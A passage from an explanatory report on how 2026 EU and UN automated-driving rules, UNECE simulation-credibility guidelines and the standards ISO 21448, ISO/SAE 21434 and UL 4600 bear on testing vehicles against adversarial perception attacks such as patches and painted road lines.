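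The EU regulation is still in force. An amendment took effect on 24 March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026) reports that it removed the limit on the number of vehicles that manufacturers can have approved for automated valet parking. When more cars run the same software, a successful attack on it becomes more attractive.

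### The new UN rules and simulation credibility

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This gives manufacturers more room to use simulated attack tests, but assessors have to judge whether each test supports the claim it is used for.

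The rules come in two forms with different legal status. The first is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to incorporate into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that a country may instead decide it can't and tell the forum why. The second is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

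UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, also has guidelines on the credibility of simulation. They assess a set of simulation tools by five properties, which apply to an attack test as follows:

- Capability means what the tools can represent, such as a printed patch in changing light.
- Accuracy means how closely the results match real data, such as a film of the same patch on a road.
- Correctness means whether the software and its data are sound. Physics steps that are too long for reliable braking distances would be a problem here.
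- Usability includes the training and experience of the people who run the tests.
- Fitness for purpose means whether the tools suit the particular claim.

CARLA can be credible for one claim but not another. A team might show that CARLA reproduces braking distances well enough to test the planner, but have no evidence that its camera images are good enough to test an adversarial patch.

UN experts are drafting guidance on how to apply the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft covers simulation credibility and safety cases but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission has proposed wording that would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the tools. It lists credibility levels and safety margins as unresolved in separate talks on replacing physical tests with virtual ones. Safety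 margins matter in attack tests because an error of a few metres in the detection distance can decide whether the car stops in time.

The summaries of the new rules by NHTSA and Connected Automated Driving don't mention adversarial attacks, but they are too short to rule out that the full texts do. In 2021, Dede and colleagues named paint on the road and stickers on stop signs as typical attacks, and recommended checking the security of AI models throughout their life. Their recommendations don't bind manufacturers.

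### ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 and UL 4600

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A typical example is a detector that misses a dirty stop sign. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a tester who uses an adversarial patch to make the detector miss the sign may have to pass the result to a different team. The result is still useful for ISO 21448 if a random patch or ordinary dirt also makes the detector miss the sign.

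ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for road vehicle cybersecurity engineering, works without the missing attack frequency by rating how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do. Feasibility can be rated by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attacker needs, and a published attack study can supply some of this information. For example, the painted-line attack required many simulated drives with a copy of the agent, but no special equipment at the roadside. A feasibility rating helps a manufacturer decide which attacks to deal with first, but it can't replace the frequency in the risk formula.

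UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product. The manufacturer must present a complete argument, including reasons for trusting any simulation it relies on, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test kilometres. A limited claim like the one worked out above for TCP would fit well into such a case.

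None of the three standards provides a test for adversarial patches with set patterns, distances and pass marks. The EU regulation connects two of them by requiring assessors to be competent in ISO 21448 (it cites the earlier, preliminary version) and able to link it to ISO/SAE 21434. It also requires manufacturers to maintain effective communication between their safety and cybersecurity departments. This communication requirement may be one of the regulation's most useful provisions for perception attacks, because the security team may know how to make the patch while the safety team knows how much distance the car needs to stop.
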